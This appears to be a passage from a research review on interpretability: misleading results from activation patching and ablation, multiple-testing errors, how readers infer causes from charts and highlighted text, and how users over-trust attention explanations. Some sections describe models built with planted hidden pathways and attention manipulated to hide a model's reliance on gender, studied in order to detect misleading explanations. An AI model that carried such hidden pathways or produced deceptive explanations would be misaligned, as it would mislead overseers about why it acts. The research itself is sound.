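*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows how easily an intervention can create a state that the model never normally enters. If all normal states lie within a circle of radius r, combining the horizontal coordinate of one state on the edge with the vertical coordinate of another can produce a point 1.41r from the centre. Grant and colleagues tested three common methods, and all produced states outside the normal distribution.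 Such states are harmless if the difference doesn't affect later layers, but they can also activate a pathway that ordinary inputs never use. Grant and colleagues stress that whether the divergence does harm depends on the claim the researcher wants to make.

An intervention may also have a large effect only because any comparable disturbance would. Kousar and Zia replaced each block's output with its average, then compared this with adding the same change with its entries shuffled. The shuffled change had the same size and was made at the same place, but was unrelated to what the block had computed. In the smallest MambaVision model, ablating a block lowered accuracy by 0.34 percentage points on average, and shuffled changes lowered it by almost as much (the 90% interval for the average difference was −0.044 to +0.016 points). Ablation did little damage in that model, but the control can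 detect a difference when there is one. In DeiT-Small, an image model that uses only attention, real ablations lowered accuracy by up to 4.2 points more than shuffled ones. The same control would work for an attention head in a language model.

Edits to the prompt have a similar problem, because a replacement removes one meaning and adds another. If the developer replaces "add a null check" with "rename this variable", the model may stop mentioning the null check because it is following the new suggestion. Trying several unrelated replacements makes this explanation less likely. Testing the unwanted change alone also helps. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) did this for a set of prompts in which the subject changed both from singular to plural and to a different noun. Changing only the noun had no effect on average.

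### Misleading results from patching part of a state

Activation patching can replace a component's whole output or only its value along one direction (a one-dimensional subspace). Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns which direction to replace, usually by looking for one that makes the model give the other prompt's answer. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that replacing a direction can produce that answer through a route the model doesn't normally use, so success isn't conclusive evidence that the direction carries the relevant information.

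A toy network turns an input x into three hidden values, (x, 0, x), and outputs the third value plus twice the second. The output therefore equals x and comes entirely from the third value. The first value is not connected to the output, and the second is connected but always zero.

Patching from an input of 6 into an input of 2, along the direction that combines the first two values equally, changes the hidden values from (2, 0, 2) to (4, 2, 2). The output becomes 2 × 2 + 2 = 6. This is the right answer for an input of 6, even though the patch did not change the third value, which is the only one that normally matters.

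Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small on a task of choosing between two names. Patching a learned direction in one feed-forward layer reduced the logit difference by 46.7%, although patching the whole layer increased it by 8%. When they removed the part of the direction that had no connection to the output, the reduction shrank to 13.5%. If the direction had been genuine, removing that part should have made little difference.

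Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, objected that even intuitive, desirable explanations can count as illusions under this definition. They attributed the practical examples to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated the directions.

Tanyel and Ayvaz explain the problem more generally. They compare every learned direction with patching the whole state at the same place, which requires no learning. For small changes, the effects of perpendicular parts of a state add up to the effect of the whole. If the whole state moves the answer by 1 and one part moves it by 3, the rest must move it by −2. So a part that has a larger effect than the whole state does not necessarily isolate the information better.

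In six small models, intervening on directions learned by DAS had a larger effect than intervening on the whole state at 16,489 of 18,221 places. At 4,300 places, the learned directions changed the output even though the whole state had no significant positive effect, but most of these changes were small. Just before the output, the learned directions typically had 1.6 to 3 times the effect of the whole state. Training the directions to match the real effect instead brought their effect to within about 3% of it, so most of the excess came from the training objective.

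Attention carried much of the excess inside the models. Freezing the later attention weights removed 58% of the excess, but only about 10% of the effect of patching the whole state. A learned patch can make later tokens attend strongly to the patched position when an ordinary change of input would not, so a bright cell that appears after such a patch may be an artefact of the patch.

In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) tested ways to detect successes of this kind. They planted hidden pathways in four language models and made sure these stayed inactive on all the test prompts. They then scored how well different measures identified the interventions that succeeded only because of a planted pathway, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect detection. The distance between the patched state and the nearest normal state scored 0.21 to 0.46 on a pronoun task, so the misleading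 patches tended to look more normal than the genuine ones. Another measure forced later neurons back into their usual ranges and checked whether the answer stayed the same. It scored 0.82 to 1.00, but was unreliable when the planted pathway kept every neuron within its usual range.

This check flagged at most 0.8% of successful interventions in unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models. It flagged about 30% in one test on Qwen2.5-7B, but that test deliberately prevented the search from using the genuine information. Misleading successes therefore seem uncommon in ordinary use, as far as this check can detect them. A developer who patches a learned direction should still report the effect of patching the whole output alongside the effect of patching that direction.

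### Necessary, sufficient and specific

Noising tests whether a component is necessary, and denoising tests whether it is sufficient. Sufficiency depends on everything the two prompts have in common, because the rest of the model still processes the corrupted prompt during denoising.

Even a necessary component may explain little about a particular task. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, looked for the heads and feed-forward blocks that five models needed for six tasks, including addition and multiple-choice science questions. For most tasks, ablating these components did more damage than ablating a random set of the same size and type. But ablating the components found for a different task did almost as much damage, with a gap of only 0.7 percentage points for one search method and 5.4 for another. In Llama-3.2-3B, all six sets shared 17 components: 14 feed-forward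 blocks and three heads, one of which was an attention-sink head.

Before claiming that a head handles pronouns, a developer should also ablate it on an unrelated task. Li and Subramani used zero ablation for their main results, which held when they repeated the experiments with mean ablation.

### From one prompt to many, and from one head to 144

Testing a claim about a task requires many prompts, but averaging over them can hide the effect on each one. If a head raises the right answer's logit by 2 on half the prompts and lowers it by 2 on the rest, its average effect is zero even though it changes the logit on every prompt.

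Li and Subramani's results indicate how well findings carry over between prompts. With one of their search methods, components that were important in at least half of 1,000 examples typically made up 89% of the set found for any single example. Components that were important in every example made up only 39% on average. When the search covered individual neurons, those important in at least half of the examples made up only 4%. A head that matters in one prompt is therefore a reasonable candidate for the next, but a neuron usually isn't.

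Screening many heads can also produce false positives. Suppose a developer ablates each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads on a set of prompts and tests every average effect at the 5% level. If none of the heads matters, about seven will still appear significant, because 144 × 0.05 = 7.2. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false positive is 99.9%. For the 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B, the expected number of false positives is 51. Some of those heads will probably have attention maps that seem to explain the result.

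The simplest correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, which gives about 0.00035 for 144 heads. The Holm procedure, which Kousar and Zia use, is slightly less strict. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/144, the next with 0.05/143 and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. Retesting the selected heads on new prompts also helps. Of seven false positives, fewer than one should pass again at the 5% level, and the selection will not inflate the new estimates.

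*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a brain-scanning study in which a dead salmon appeared to respond to photographs of people because the analysis did not correct for multiple tests. The paper reproduces the mistake with a language model whose weights are random. Across 300 sentences from film reviews, some of the model's internal values correlated with sentiment at the 5% level. A correction would remove these results, but the paper warns that other effects can be larger than chance and still no larger than those the same analysis finds in a randomised network. A correction is not enough for ablations either, because few heads have an effect of exactly zero, and almost all of them become significant with enough prompts. The size of the effect compared with a matched control then matters more than the p-value.

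### The strongest sentence each result permits

The table uses the code-review example, with "null check" as the answer under test. The suspected cause is the retrieved recommendation, and the control is another sentence from the same review, replaced with text of the same length. "No effect" means the developer has ruled out any effect large enough to matter, which a non-significant result doesn't show. Kousar and Zia set a margin of 0.10 percentage points and required the whole 90% interval to lie inside it.

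| Replacing the recommendation | Replacing the control sentence | Strongest sentence the developer can write |
|---|---|---|
| Effect | No effect | "In this prompt, the recommendation influenced the answer, compared with the replacements we tried." |
| Effect | Similar effect | "The answer is sensitive to edits of this size, and we can't tell whether the recommendation itself mattered." |
| No effect | Effect | "The answer did not need the recommendation, given everything else in this prompt." |
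| No effect | No effect | "The test was inconclusive, because neither edit changed the outcome." |

If both edits have an effect but editing the recommendation has a clearly larger one, the developer can attribute only the difference to the recommendation. The third sentence allows for redundancy, since the model may have used the recommendation even if it could produce the same output without it.

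### Whether interventions settle the mechanism

Some researchers object that even a full set of successful interventions doesn't identify a unique mechanism. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested this on networks small enough to examine every candidate explanation. One network had two hidden layers of three units and computed whether exactly one of two inputs was true. Many parts of it reproduced its behaviour perfectly, and a single part could have several valid interpretations. Two different algorithms also passed the causal tests perfectly, each in more than one location in the network.

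Nobody can examine every candidate in a large language model, but Li and Subramani's results suggest the same conclusion. Their two search methods found components for the same task that overlapped by only 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the components that one of the methods found for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56. The choice of method thus affected which components were found more than the choice of task did.

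One reply is that an explanation need not be unique if it predicts what the model will do or helps people control it. Méloux and colleagues set out this pragmatic position. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* adopts it and proposes treating an explanation as a simplified model built for a stated purpose, and testing it against explicit alternatives. But two explanations can make the same predictions in every test so far and different predictions on new inputs. The reply therefore works only if the tests cover the kind of inputs for which the developer will use the explanation.

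Another reply is to set stricter requirements for an explanation. More targeted interventions can separate redundant pathways, and limiting the complexity of explanations reduces the number of candidates, but neither guarantees that only one will remain.

The objection has less force against the modest claims in the table. "Replacing the recommendation made 'null check' less likely" describes a difference between two runs, so it stays true whatever algorithm the model uses. The objection applies more strongly to a claim about mechanism, such as "This head copies the recommendation into the answer", because other explanations may pass the same tests.

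## How charts and highlighted text lead readers to infer causes

Readers of charts often draw causal conclusions without evidence from an intervention. Researchers have measured how these conclusions depend on the format of the data, the reader's existing beliefs and, in highlighted text, details as minor as word length.

### The same data as bars, lines, dots and text

Xiong, Shapiro and colleagues (2019), in *Illusion of Causality in Visualized Data*, generated 100 data points with a correlation of 0.6 and varied only the labels and the format. The labels covered four topics, from smoking and lung cancer to Internet Explorer use and the US homicide rate. The formats were a two-bar chart, a line graph, a scatter plot, and a short text that gave the same two averages as the bars.

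Each of the 136 participants saw every topic once and every format once. They wrote down what they concluded from the data, then rated two statements from 0 to 100. For the breakfast topic, one statement was that students who eat breakfast more often tend to have higher grades, and the other was that students would get higher grades if they ate breakfast more often.

| Format | Agreement with the causal statement | Wrote a causal conclusion | Wrote a correlational conclusion |
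|---|---|---|---|
| Bar chart | 76.6 | 34% | 53% |
| Text | 71.3 | 39% | 50% |
| Line graph | 68.4 | 18% | 76% |
| Scatter plot | 67.3 | 21% | 69% |

The format made no significant difference to agreement with the correlational statement, so the bars didn't simply make the relationship look stronger. But by the study's measure of effect size, the plausibility of the topic explained about ten times as much of the variation in causal ratings as the format did. Agreeing with the causal statement is also sometimes correct, since smoking does cause cancer. The evidence that format matters is the difference in ratings between the rows, because the data were identical.

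In the written answers, everyone who drew a causal conclusion treated the variable on the horizontal axis as the cause. Participants mentioned a third variable in only 24% to 31% of the answers, with no significant difference between formats. Two participants who saw bars mentioned "experiments", although the instructions said that the data came from a survey.

A two-bar chart differs from a scatter plot in its marks and in how much it averages the data. Xiong and colleagues separated these two factors in a second experiment, with 129 new participants and abstract labels such as "X" and "Y". They sorted the data into two, eight or sixteen bins and showed the bin averages as bars, lines or dots.

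| Bins | Correlational agreement, all marks | Causal agreement, all marks | Causal, bars | Causal, lines | Causal, dots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 92.3 | 84.8 | 72.8 | 94.4 | 87.2 |
| 8 | 92.3 | 83.0 | 89.4 | 84.9 | 74.5 |
| 16 | 69.8 | 63.7 | 60.8 | 54.1 | 76.4 |

In the table, correlational agreement fell along with causal agreement, and the gap between them stayed at 6 to 9 points. Averaging removes scatter, so participants may just have seen a cleaner relationship and rated both statements accordingly. The table therefore doesn't fully support the usual summary that more averaging makes data look more causal. The pattern was also inconsistent across marks. Eight bars scored higher than two, and the differences between the dot plots were not significant.

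A third experiment plotted individual values without averaging. Dots scored 55.5 for causal agreement, lines 52.0 and bars 43.2, and the order was the same for correlational agreement. Bars therefore do not especially suggest causation in themselves. Xiong and colleagues suspect that two bars scored high in the first experiment because they resemble a comparison between a treatment group and a control group, but they did not test this.

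Borland, Wang and Gotz (2024), in *Using Counterfactuals to Improve Causal Inferences from Visualizations*, point out that participants read causes into every chart type, so avoiding one type doesn't solve the problem. (They propose adding counterfactual comparisons to charts instead.)

### What readers believe before they see the chart

The large effect of topic suggests that readers form much of a causal conclusion before they look at the data. Wang, Borland and colleagues (2024) measured these prior beliefs in *Causal Priors and Their Influence on Judgements of Causality in Visualized Data*. They assembled 56 pairs of concepts, mostly from popular public datasets, and asked people, without showing them charts, how much an increase in one would cause an increase in the other, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (entirely). The average rating for a pair is its causal prior. Of the 92 people in the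 analysis, 86 gave ice cream sales and shark attacks a 1, while 85 gave alcohol consumption and the severity of liver disorders a 4 or a 5.

In a second study, 229 other people answered the same questions with a chart of invented data beside each one. The association in the chart took one of five strengths from 0 to 1. For line charts, the fitted model is

rating = 0.91 + 0.56p + 1.74a − 0.14pa

where p is the causal prior and a is the strength of the association. For a pair with a prior of 4, a flat line gives a predicted rating of 3.15. For a pair with a prior of 1, the steepest line gives 3.07. On this model, a strong prior belief with no visible support counts for about as much as the strongest visible association between two things that hardly anyone would connect.

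The last term is negative, so the chart matters less when the prior is high. Going from the flattest line to the steepest adds 1.60 points to the average rating at a prior of 1 and 1.18 at a prior of 4. The full model accounts for only 17% of the variation in ratings. The priors also come from a different group of people, so the study can't show how far any one reader changed their mind.

Wang, Borland and colleagues also offer a simpler rule, in which readers move about 37% of the way from the prior to the visible association. That figure needs more caution because the regression behind it subtracts the prior from both quantities it compares, which would produce a positive slope even if people had answered at random.

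The results on confidence are more worrying for anyone who uses charts to debug. When the prior was in the middle of the range, people who saw a chart were more confident than people who saw only the names, regardless of how strong the association was. A chart of an association shouldn't make anyone much surer about a cause, though some of the added confidence may be reasonable, since a flat line is also evidence.

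The ratings also depended more on the visible association in line and bar charts than in scatter plots. This is weak evidence that chart type matters, because each pair of concepts appeared in only one type of chart.

### Readers who are too cautious

Charts do not always lead readers to overestimate causes. *Causal Support* (Kale, Wu and Hullman, 2021) compared readers' judgements with a correct answer and found nearly the opposite. Participants saw how many people in a sample had received a treatment, carried a gene and developed a disease. They then divided 100 votes between the explanation that the treatment prevented the disease and the explanation that it did nothing. The correct answer was the probability of each explanation given the data, calculated by simulation.

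The main measure was how strongly the votes responded to the evidence, expressed as a slope on a log-odds scale. The ideal slope is 1. With a slope of 0.5, a reader who sees evidence favouring the treatment by 9 to 1 would vote as if it were 3 to 1, giving the treatment 75 of 100 votes when the evidence supports 90.

The slopes were far below 1 in every format, both in the first experiment (408 participants) and in a second, harder one on confounding (519 participants). Participants did not do reliably better with bar charts, arrays of dots or interactive charts than with a plain table of numbers. When the evidence was evenly balanced, participants using most formats gave the treatment fewer than half of their votes. They also responded more to evidence against an effect than to evidence for one, and gave too little weight to large samples.

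Interaction had mixed effects. One design showed three linked bar charts, and clicking a bar filtered the others. People who clicked did better, while those who never clicked were almost completely insensitive to the evidence because the comparison they needed wasn't on the screen. In another design, which let users merge groups, interaction seemed to make them do slightly worse, but the difference was not reliable.

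These results are compatible with those of Xiong and colleagues because the tasks differ. Kale and colleagues showed every participant a diagram of each rival explanation and paid a bonus for accuracy. In the breakfast example, participants rated a single causal statement and had to think of any alternatives themselves, which most did not. Spelling out the alternatives plausibly makes readers more cautious, but no experiment discussed here varied only that factor. Too much caution also seems risky, since it would lead readers to dismiss real effects.

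### Highlighted words

Attention maps look more like shaded text than like bar charts. Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022), in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, showed 50 crowdworkers 150 sentences from English reviews, with each word in some shade of red. The shading supposedly showed how important each word was to a sentiment model, but the scores were random. Participants rated how important one word in each sentence was to the model, on a scale from 1 to 7, for a total of 7,500 ratings.

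Random scores make the experiment easy to interpret. Since the shade had no connection with the word, any other property that predicted the ratings had to work through the reader or the display. The shade had by far the largest effect, so people did read the colours. But several other things mattered as well:

- Ratings rose with the length of the word up to about eight characters, then fell.
- Words in longer sentences got lower ratings.
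- The same shade counted for less when other words in the sentence were darker.
- Strongly positive or negative words got higher ratings than neutral ones.
- Ratings drifted upwards over the course of the 150 sentences.

The effect of word length is the best established. It reappeared in a German study with a fact-checking task and in an English study that used scores computed from a real model. The cause is probably the larger coloured area of longer words, since the effect disappeared when Schuff and colleagues replaced the shading with a bar for each word.

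The evidence for an effect of emotional words is weaker. Schuff and colleagues suspect that people answered the easier question of which words they themselves would use to judge the review. Some comments support this. One participant gave a strongly coloured full stop only a 3 and was unsure why a full stop would be important. But the effect did not reappear with scores from a real model, and the German study did not test it.

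*Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues, 2023), a follow-up with 100 participants and sentences from Wikipedia, found that the shading of one word changes how people read a neighbouring word. With random scores, a word such as "York" seemed more important when "New" was darker, but only if "York" itself had a medium shade. A dark neighbour that did not form a phrase with the word made it seem less important. With scores from a real attribution method, both effects appeared again but came from the word on the right. Designers can expect neighbouring words to matter, but they can't yet predict in which direction.

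### Filling the gaps with one's own understanding

Sevastjanova and El-Assady, in *Beware the Rationalization Trap!*, explain why text is especially likely to lead readers to infer causes. People understand language quickly and without conscious effort, so they rarely notice how much they are interpreting. Explanations of language models are nearly always incomplete. In what the paper calls rationalisation, readers fill the gaps with reasons that would make sense for a person, and then attribute those reasons to the model.

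In their account, the outcome depends on whether the explanation is accurate and how the reader responds to it. An accurate explanation leads to understanding if it fits what the reader already thinks or if the reader changes their mind. A reader who refuses to change their mind may explain it away. An inaccurate explanation gives a trusting reader a false picture of the model, but a sceptical reader learns nothing from it and is not harmed.

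This is a position paper with no experiment of its own. It also relies on the claim that language models learn only the form of language and not its meaning, which many researchers dispute. The argument works without that claim, because it only requires that a model can reach the same answer as a person by a different method. GPT-2 small, for example, chose between two names in a way that a reader would probably not have guessed from the sentence.

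The studies of highlighted text give the argument some support, mainly through participants' comments. The results on causal priors also fit it, since people had definite views on causes before they saw any data.

### What this suggests about attention maps

None of these studies used attention maps, so applying their findings to attention maps is an inference. The charts showed relationships between everyday quantities, not the workings of a model. Most participants were crowdworkers, and developers, who know more about models, may respond differently. More general education, though, was not consistently associated with lower causal ratings. In the experiments by Xiong and colleagues, people with more education gave slightly lower ratings in the first experiment and slightly higher ones in the third.

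People who pay attention to something usually take it into account, so the name "attention" could suggest influence before the reader looks at the chart. No study here compared the name with a neutral label such as "mixing weight". One participant in a study by Schuff and colleagues explained a low rating for a pale word with the comment "It probably didn't even notice the last name". The question had asked only about importance, so this participant thought of the model as noticing things without being prompted to.

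The ratings for line graphs don't transfer to BertViz, where lines join two tokens rather than successive values. A line between two words may well look like a route along which something travels, but this has yet to be tested. The habit of treating the horizontal axis as the cause seems more relevant. In a heatmap, it would lead people to read the column token, which receives the attention, as the cause and the row token as the effect. The head also moves information in that direction, so the causal reading feels natural.

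*Averaging over heads.* Averaging over heads combines different parts of a model rather than neighbouring data points, but like binning it can replace a scattered picture with a smoother one. The second experiment by Xiong and colleagues gives some reason to expect that readers will agree more with causal claims when they see the smoother picture. Results for bars and dots were inconsistent, so this prediction is weak, and the arithmetic objections to averaging are much stronger.

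In shaded text, a long token has a larger coloured area than a short one with the same weight. A heatmap gives every token a cell of the same size, so it should avoid that bias. In both displays, how important a token looks also depends on the other tokens shown. An attention sink that takes up most of the colour range could make every other token look unimportant, and hiding the sink could make them look important.

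Patterns that the reader already expected are probably the most serious problem. If prior causal beliefs affect how people read attention maps as they do charts, even weak attention between "She" and "nurse" in Vig's example will seem to confirm the link, and a lack of attention will do little to weaken the reader's belief in it. The developer can also browse the heads and stop at a map that looks right, which participants in the chart studies could not do.

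The same habit leads people to dismiss what they did not expect. A reader who assumes punctuation can't matter will ignore a brightly highlighted full stop. That is often right, since many such tokens are attention sinks that add little to the output. But the reader would also ignore the full stop in a layer where the model had stored information about the whole sentence at that position.

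## How far users over-trust attention explanations

A person over-trusts an attention map when they accept a causal reading of it more often, or more confidently, than the evidence warrants. To measure this, researchers must know what influenced the model and ask people what they think influenced it. Hardly any studies of attention explanations do both. Most measure whether people like an explanation or trust the system, neither of which shows what they think influenced the model.

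### Helpfulness, trust and causal belief

In the code-review example, a developer might see the retrieved recommendation highlighted next to the model's request for a null check. The developer may find the highlight helpful because it leads them to the relevant passage. They may trust the model and add the null check without looking at the code. Or they may believe that the recommendation caused the request.

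Any of these attitudes can occur without the others. A highlight on the relevant passage saves reading time even if the passage had no effect on the model's answer. If an accurate explanation shows that the model copied an irrelevant comment, the developer should accept the causal claim and trust the model less. A fall in trust can therefore mean that the explanation worked, and a rise is a problem only if the model or the explanation doesn't warrant it.

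Researchers use "trust" for several measurements, such as users' ratings of the system, their ratings of the explanation, or their ability to predict when the model will fail. Two studies can therefore report opposite results on "trust" without contradicting each other.

### A biased classifier and three graduate students

*Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* (Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) provides the most direct evidence of people drawing a false causal conclusion. The researchers trained recurrent networks to distinguish surgeons from other physicians using short biographies. Most surgeons in the data were men, and the researchers made gender an even better clue by cutting the numbers of female surgeons and male physicians to a tenth. A network given the gender words classified 96.4% of biographies correctly, compared with 93.3% for one without them.

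Three graduate students who knew nothing about the project then looked at predictions with the attention weights shown as highlights. For each of 50 examples per condition, they said whether gender had influenced the prediction. At the end of each condition, they rated from 1 to 4 how well the highlighted words showed what had influenced the model's predictions.

| Highlights | Predictions that students thought gender had influenced | Trust in the highlights |
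|---|---|---|
| Original attention | 66% | 3.00 |
| Attention moved off the gender words | 0% | 2.67 |
| Attention mostly on one uninformative word | 0% | 1.00 |

All three models relied on gender to reach about 96% accuracy. The students gave the lowest possible rating to highlights that picked out a single uninformative word. But they trusted the highlights in the second row, which still fell on sensible words such as "medicine", almost as much as the originals. They trusted highlights that looked plausible, which is the risk that Jacovi and Goldberg describe.

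The trust scores deserve less weight than they usually get. Each student gave one rating per condition, so the scores of 3.00 and 2.67 come from totals of nine and eight points, a difference of one point. The question was also about the highlights rather than the model. This makes it a general question about causal belief, and the students were not asked whether they would rely on the classifier.

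The wording also matters for the 0%. The instructions described the highlighted words as "thought to be responsible for a particular prediction", and the negative answer read "No, I have no reason to suspect that gender influenced the prediction." A student who accepted the instructions and saw no highlighted gender word had no reason to suspect it. The three students also agreed almost perfectly (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.97, where 1 is complete agreement), as if they all followed a rule such as "answer yes when a gender word is coloured". The experiment therefore shows how completely people can follow highlights presented as reasons, but not what they would infer from an unlabelled heatmap. However, a tool that labels its map "what the model focused on" gives its users much the same instruction.

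We also don't know whether 66% was the right answer for the original highlights. Pruthi and colleagues showed that the models used gender overall, but not which of the 50 predictions depended on it. A network without the gender words still got 93.3% right, so gender may have been unnecessary for many predictions. The students could have overestimated gender's influence in the first condition and missed it in the second. Replacing the gender words in each biography and recording how the prediction changed would have settled this.

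### Data scientists who took plots at face value

Data scientists may be harder to mislead than graduate students reading biographies. *Interpreting Interpretability* (Kaur, Nori and colleagues, 2020) studied data scientists, though with plots of tabular data instead of attention maps. Half the participants used a generalised additive model (GAM), which adds up a separate curve for each input, so the curves show exactly what the model computes. The others used SHAP, a method that gives each input a share of the credit for a prediction, on a model made of decision trees.

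The researchers identified six common problems from interviews with six data scientists and built them into a task about predicting income from 1994 US census data. For example, they replaced the ages of 10% of the high earners with 38, the average age, so the predictions spiked at 38. Eleven data scientists at a large technology company then explored the data, the model and the plots, and answered questions designed to reveal the problems.

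Participants found 2.5 of the six problems on average, although any expression of confusion or suspicion counted as finding one. Ten realised that a model trained on 1994 data might not suit the present. Only four questioned the spike at 38, and only one noticed that "Federal Employee", "Federal Worker" and "Federal Govt." were the same category. Yet participants rated their confidence that they understood the plots at 5.6 out of 7. One said of the spike, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

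This participant was using a GAM, so the plot showed the model correctly. The participant mistakenly accepted that the model had learned something real about people aged 38. That is over-trust in the model and its data, which differs from believing a false account of what the model did. An attention map can also encourage this kind of over-trust. By contrast, two other participants largely stopped using the tools because the plots lacked the content or clarity they expected. Average self-reported trust in the tools changed little, from 3.70 before the task to 3.90 afterwards, so a trust questionnaire alone would not have revealed either behaviour.

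A survey of 197 data scientists came closer to testing belief in a false explanation. About half saw the normal plots. The rest saw overall and single-case explanations of the same model, but with the input names rearranged so that the least important inputs appeared to be the most important.

Participants who saw the rearranged names were less confident that the *model* was reasonable, but no less confident that the *explanation* was. Kaur and colleagues find the first result reassuring because it means people looked at the content of the plots. I find the combination worrying because participants blamed the model when the explanation was false and the model had not changed. A developer who did the same with an attention map would try to fix a fault the model might not have.

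The rearranged names also made no significant difference to how ready participants thought the model was for deployment, or to how often they voiced suspicions. About two thirds of all participants gave favourable deployment ratings. Only 5.6% could accurately describe the axis that showed the score in explanations of single predictions, and only 1.9% could do so for the other two types of plot. Around half did not understand the axis at all.

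People with more machine learning experience read the plots more accurately and gave lower deployment ratings. The paper describes experience as strongly related to lower confidence in the explanations and the model, but the correlations are −0.17 and −0.27, so experience accounts for only about 3% and 7% of the variation. These exploratory analyses suggest that experience offers a little protection against over-trust.

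### What programmers prefer

In the study closest to this report's subject, *Do Large Language Models Pay Similar Attention Like Human Programmers*, Kou, Chen and colleagues (2024) asked 22 computer science students to compare highlights for CodeGen-2.7B, a model that writes code from a description. The students had an average of 5.6 years of programming experience. For eight tasks, they read the description and the generated code, then saw the ten most important words according to three measures whose names the researchers withheld.

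One measure summed the model's attention weights. Another multiplied gradients by the input. The third was SHAP, which in this case deletes words from the description and records how the output changes. Students rated their agreement with three statements from 1 to 7:

| Measure | Matches my own attention | Explains the success or failure | I want to see this in real work |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 5.13 | Highest | 5.04 |
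| Gradient × input | 4.59 | 0.59 below SHAP | 4.56 |
| Attention weights | 3.62 | 1.26 below SHAP | 3.48 |

(The paper names last-layer attention in its design and attention from all layers in its results, so it isn't clear which version the students rated.)

Programmers preferred the only measure based on intervention, which is encouraging, but they had no way to check it and could judge only whether the highlighted words seemed sensible. Their ratings for "explains" rose and fell with their ratings for "matches my own attention", as we would expect if they were rating plausibility. Kou and colleagues did not test which highlights were faithful to CodeGen on those eight tasks.

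Even the students' sense of a match is hard to interpret, because the measure they thought closest to their own reading was not the closest to what other programmers had marked. In a separate comparison across 1,138 tasks, the researchers measured how well CodeGen's ten most important words overlapped with words that two programmers had marked as essential. With 100% as a perfect match, gradients scored 49.2%, last-layer attention 45.2%, SHAP 41.1% and attention from all layers 39.3%. The students' eight tasks may have been too few to represent the whole set.

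Although the students found SHAP explanatory, 14 of the 22 still lacked confidence in the model after the comparison. Some wanted to see which parts of the description led to which parts of the code, which a set of highlights for the whole output can't show.

Experienced researchers can over-interpret highlights too. Kou and colleagues examined 211 incorrect programs by CodeGen and GPT-4 and concluded that attention explained 57 of the errors, or 27%. They scored "attention" by replacing each word and comparing the new code with the old. A low score shows that the replacement changed little, so it is better evidence than an attention weight. In one task, the program had to match an "a" followed by zero or more "b"s, but it required at least one "b". None of the words in "followed by zero or more" were among the highest-scoring, and the researchers took this as the reason for the error.

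This conclusion has two problems. The researchers looked only at failures, so they can't say how often the highlights also skipped an important phrase when the code was correct. And in 25 of the 57 cases, the highlights fell on the right word. One task asked for a Bell number, a quantity in combinatorics, and the model computed a factorial although "bell" was highlighted. If an error can be blamed on either a missing highlight or a present one, almost no highlight could be evidence against the explanation.

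### People who found the highlights unconvincing

Other studies suggest that attention explanations have little effect on people. Carvallo, Parra and colleagues (2025), in *User Perception of Attention Visualizations*, asked five medical experts to sort research articles by type, such as randomised trials and systematic reviews. Each expert labelled 200 articles with help from XLNet, a transformer with an average F1 score of 0.97 on this task (1 is perfect). The interface showed the model's suggestion and its probability. Depending on the condition, it also showed attention as background colour, as the darkness of the text or as a bar below each word.

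After every article, the experts rated how helpful the highlights were, from 1 to 5. The highest average rating was around 3. For systematic reviews, background colour scored 2.58 and bars 1.75, although people generally read the length of a bar more precisely than a shade. The predicted probability scored above 4 for every type of article, regardless of how the interface displayed attention.

The experts may have been right to think little of the highlights. Carvallo and colleagues averaged the attention weights over all heads in the last layer, and such averages often predict influence poorly. The experts also had a reliable suggestion and an abstract they could read, so the highlights could add little. A probability is at least an estimate of whether the suggestion is right, but attention may not indicate this. *Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that in models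 that read images and text, the sharpness of an attention map carried no information about whether the answer was correct. It advises against showing such maps to users as a sign of reliability.

These results don't show whether the experts trusted the highlights as explanations, because they rated only helpfulness. An expert can consider a highlighted word useless for sorting articles and still assume it was the reason for the model's suggestion. The 1,000 ratings also came from only five people, so one person's habits could have shifted the averages considerably.

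In *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, Akula and Zhu (2022) had many more participants but used a different kind of explanation. They randomly divided 180 psychology students into nine groups, or about 20 per group if the split was even. All groups saw images of birds and the predictions of VGG-16, an image classifier that is not a transformer. Five groups also saw saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image estimated to matter most to the prediction. These maps did not show attention weights. Three other groups saw explanations based on concepts or contrasting cases, and one group saw no explanation.

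The students then predicted when the classifier would be right or wrong. Those who had seen saliency maps did not predict significantly better or worse than those who had seen no explanation. Two of the alternatives, one based on concepts and one on counterfactual images, led to significantly better predictions than the saliency maps. Students rated the five kinds of saliency map 1.5 to 2.1 out of 9 for usefulness, compared with 6.1 to 7.4 for the three alternatives.

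Akula and Zhu describe the first result as no gain in trust, but they define trust in an unusual way. Their positive score is the share of the classifier's correct predictions that a student expected to be correct, and their negative score is the share of its errors that the student expected to be errors. A student who always expects the classifier to be right scores 100% and 0%, while one who guesses by tossing a coin scores about 50% on each. Their measure of reliance is proportional to the sum of the two scores, so it would be the same for blind trust and guessing.

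The separate scores are more informative, because if saliency maps had led to blind trust, the positive score should have risen and the negative score fallen. Neither changed significantly. This is evidence against a large increase in over-trust, but the paper's text gives no trust scores, and a study with groups of that size could easily have missed a moderate effect. The study therefore gives good reason to doubt that saliency maps helped students predict this classifier, but no evidence on whether students believed that the highlighted feathers or beaks had caused the predictions.

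### Confidence and understanding

The contrary results show that people don't automatically welcome highlights, but how an explanation is presented can still change how people feel about it. Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, showed 128 people explanation plots, including SHAP plots and saliency maps, with and without a text written by a language model. The text raised perceived understanding by 0.35 points and perceived trust by 0.26 points on five-point scales. Participants with the least previous exposure to such plots gained the most.

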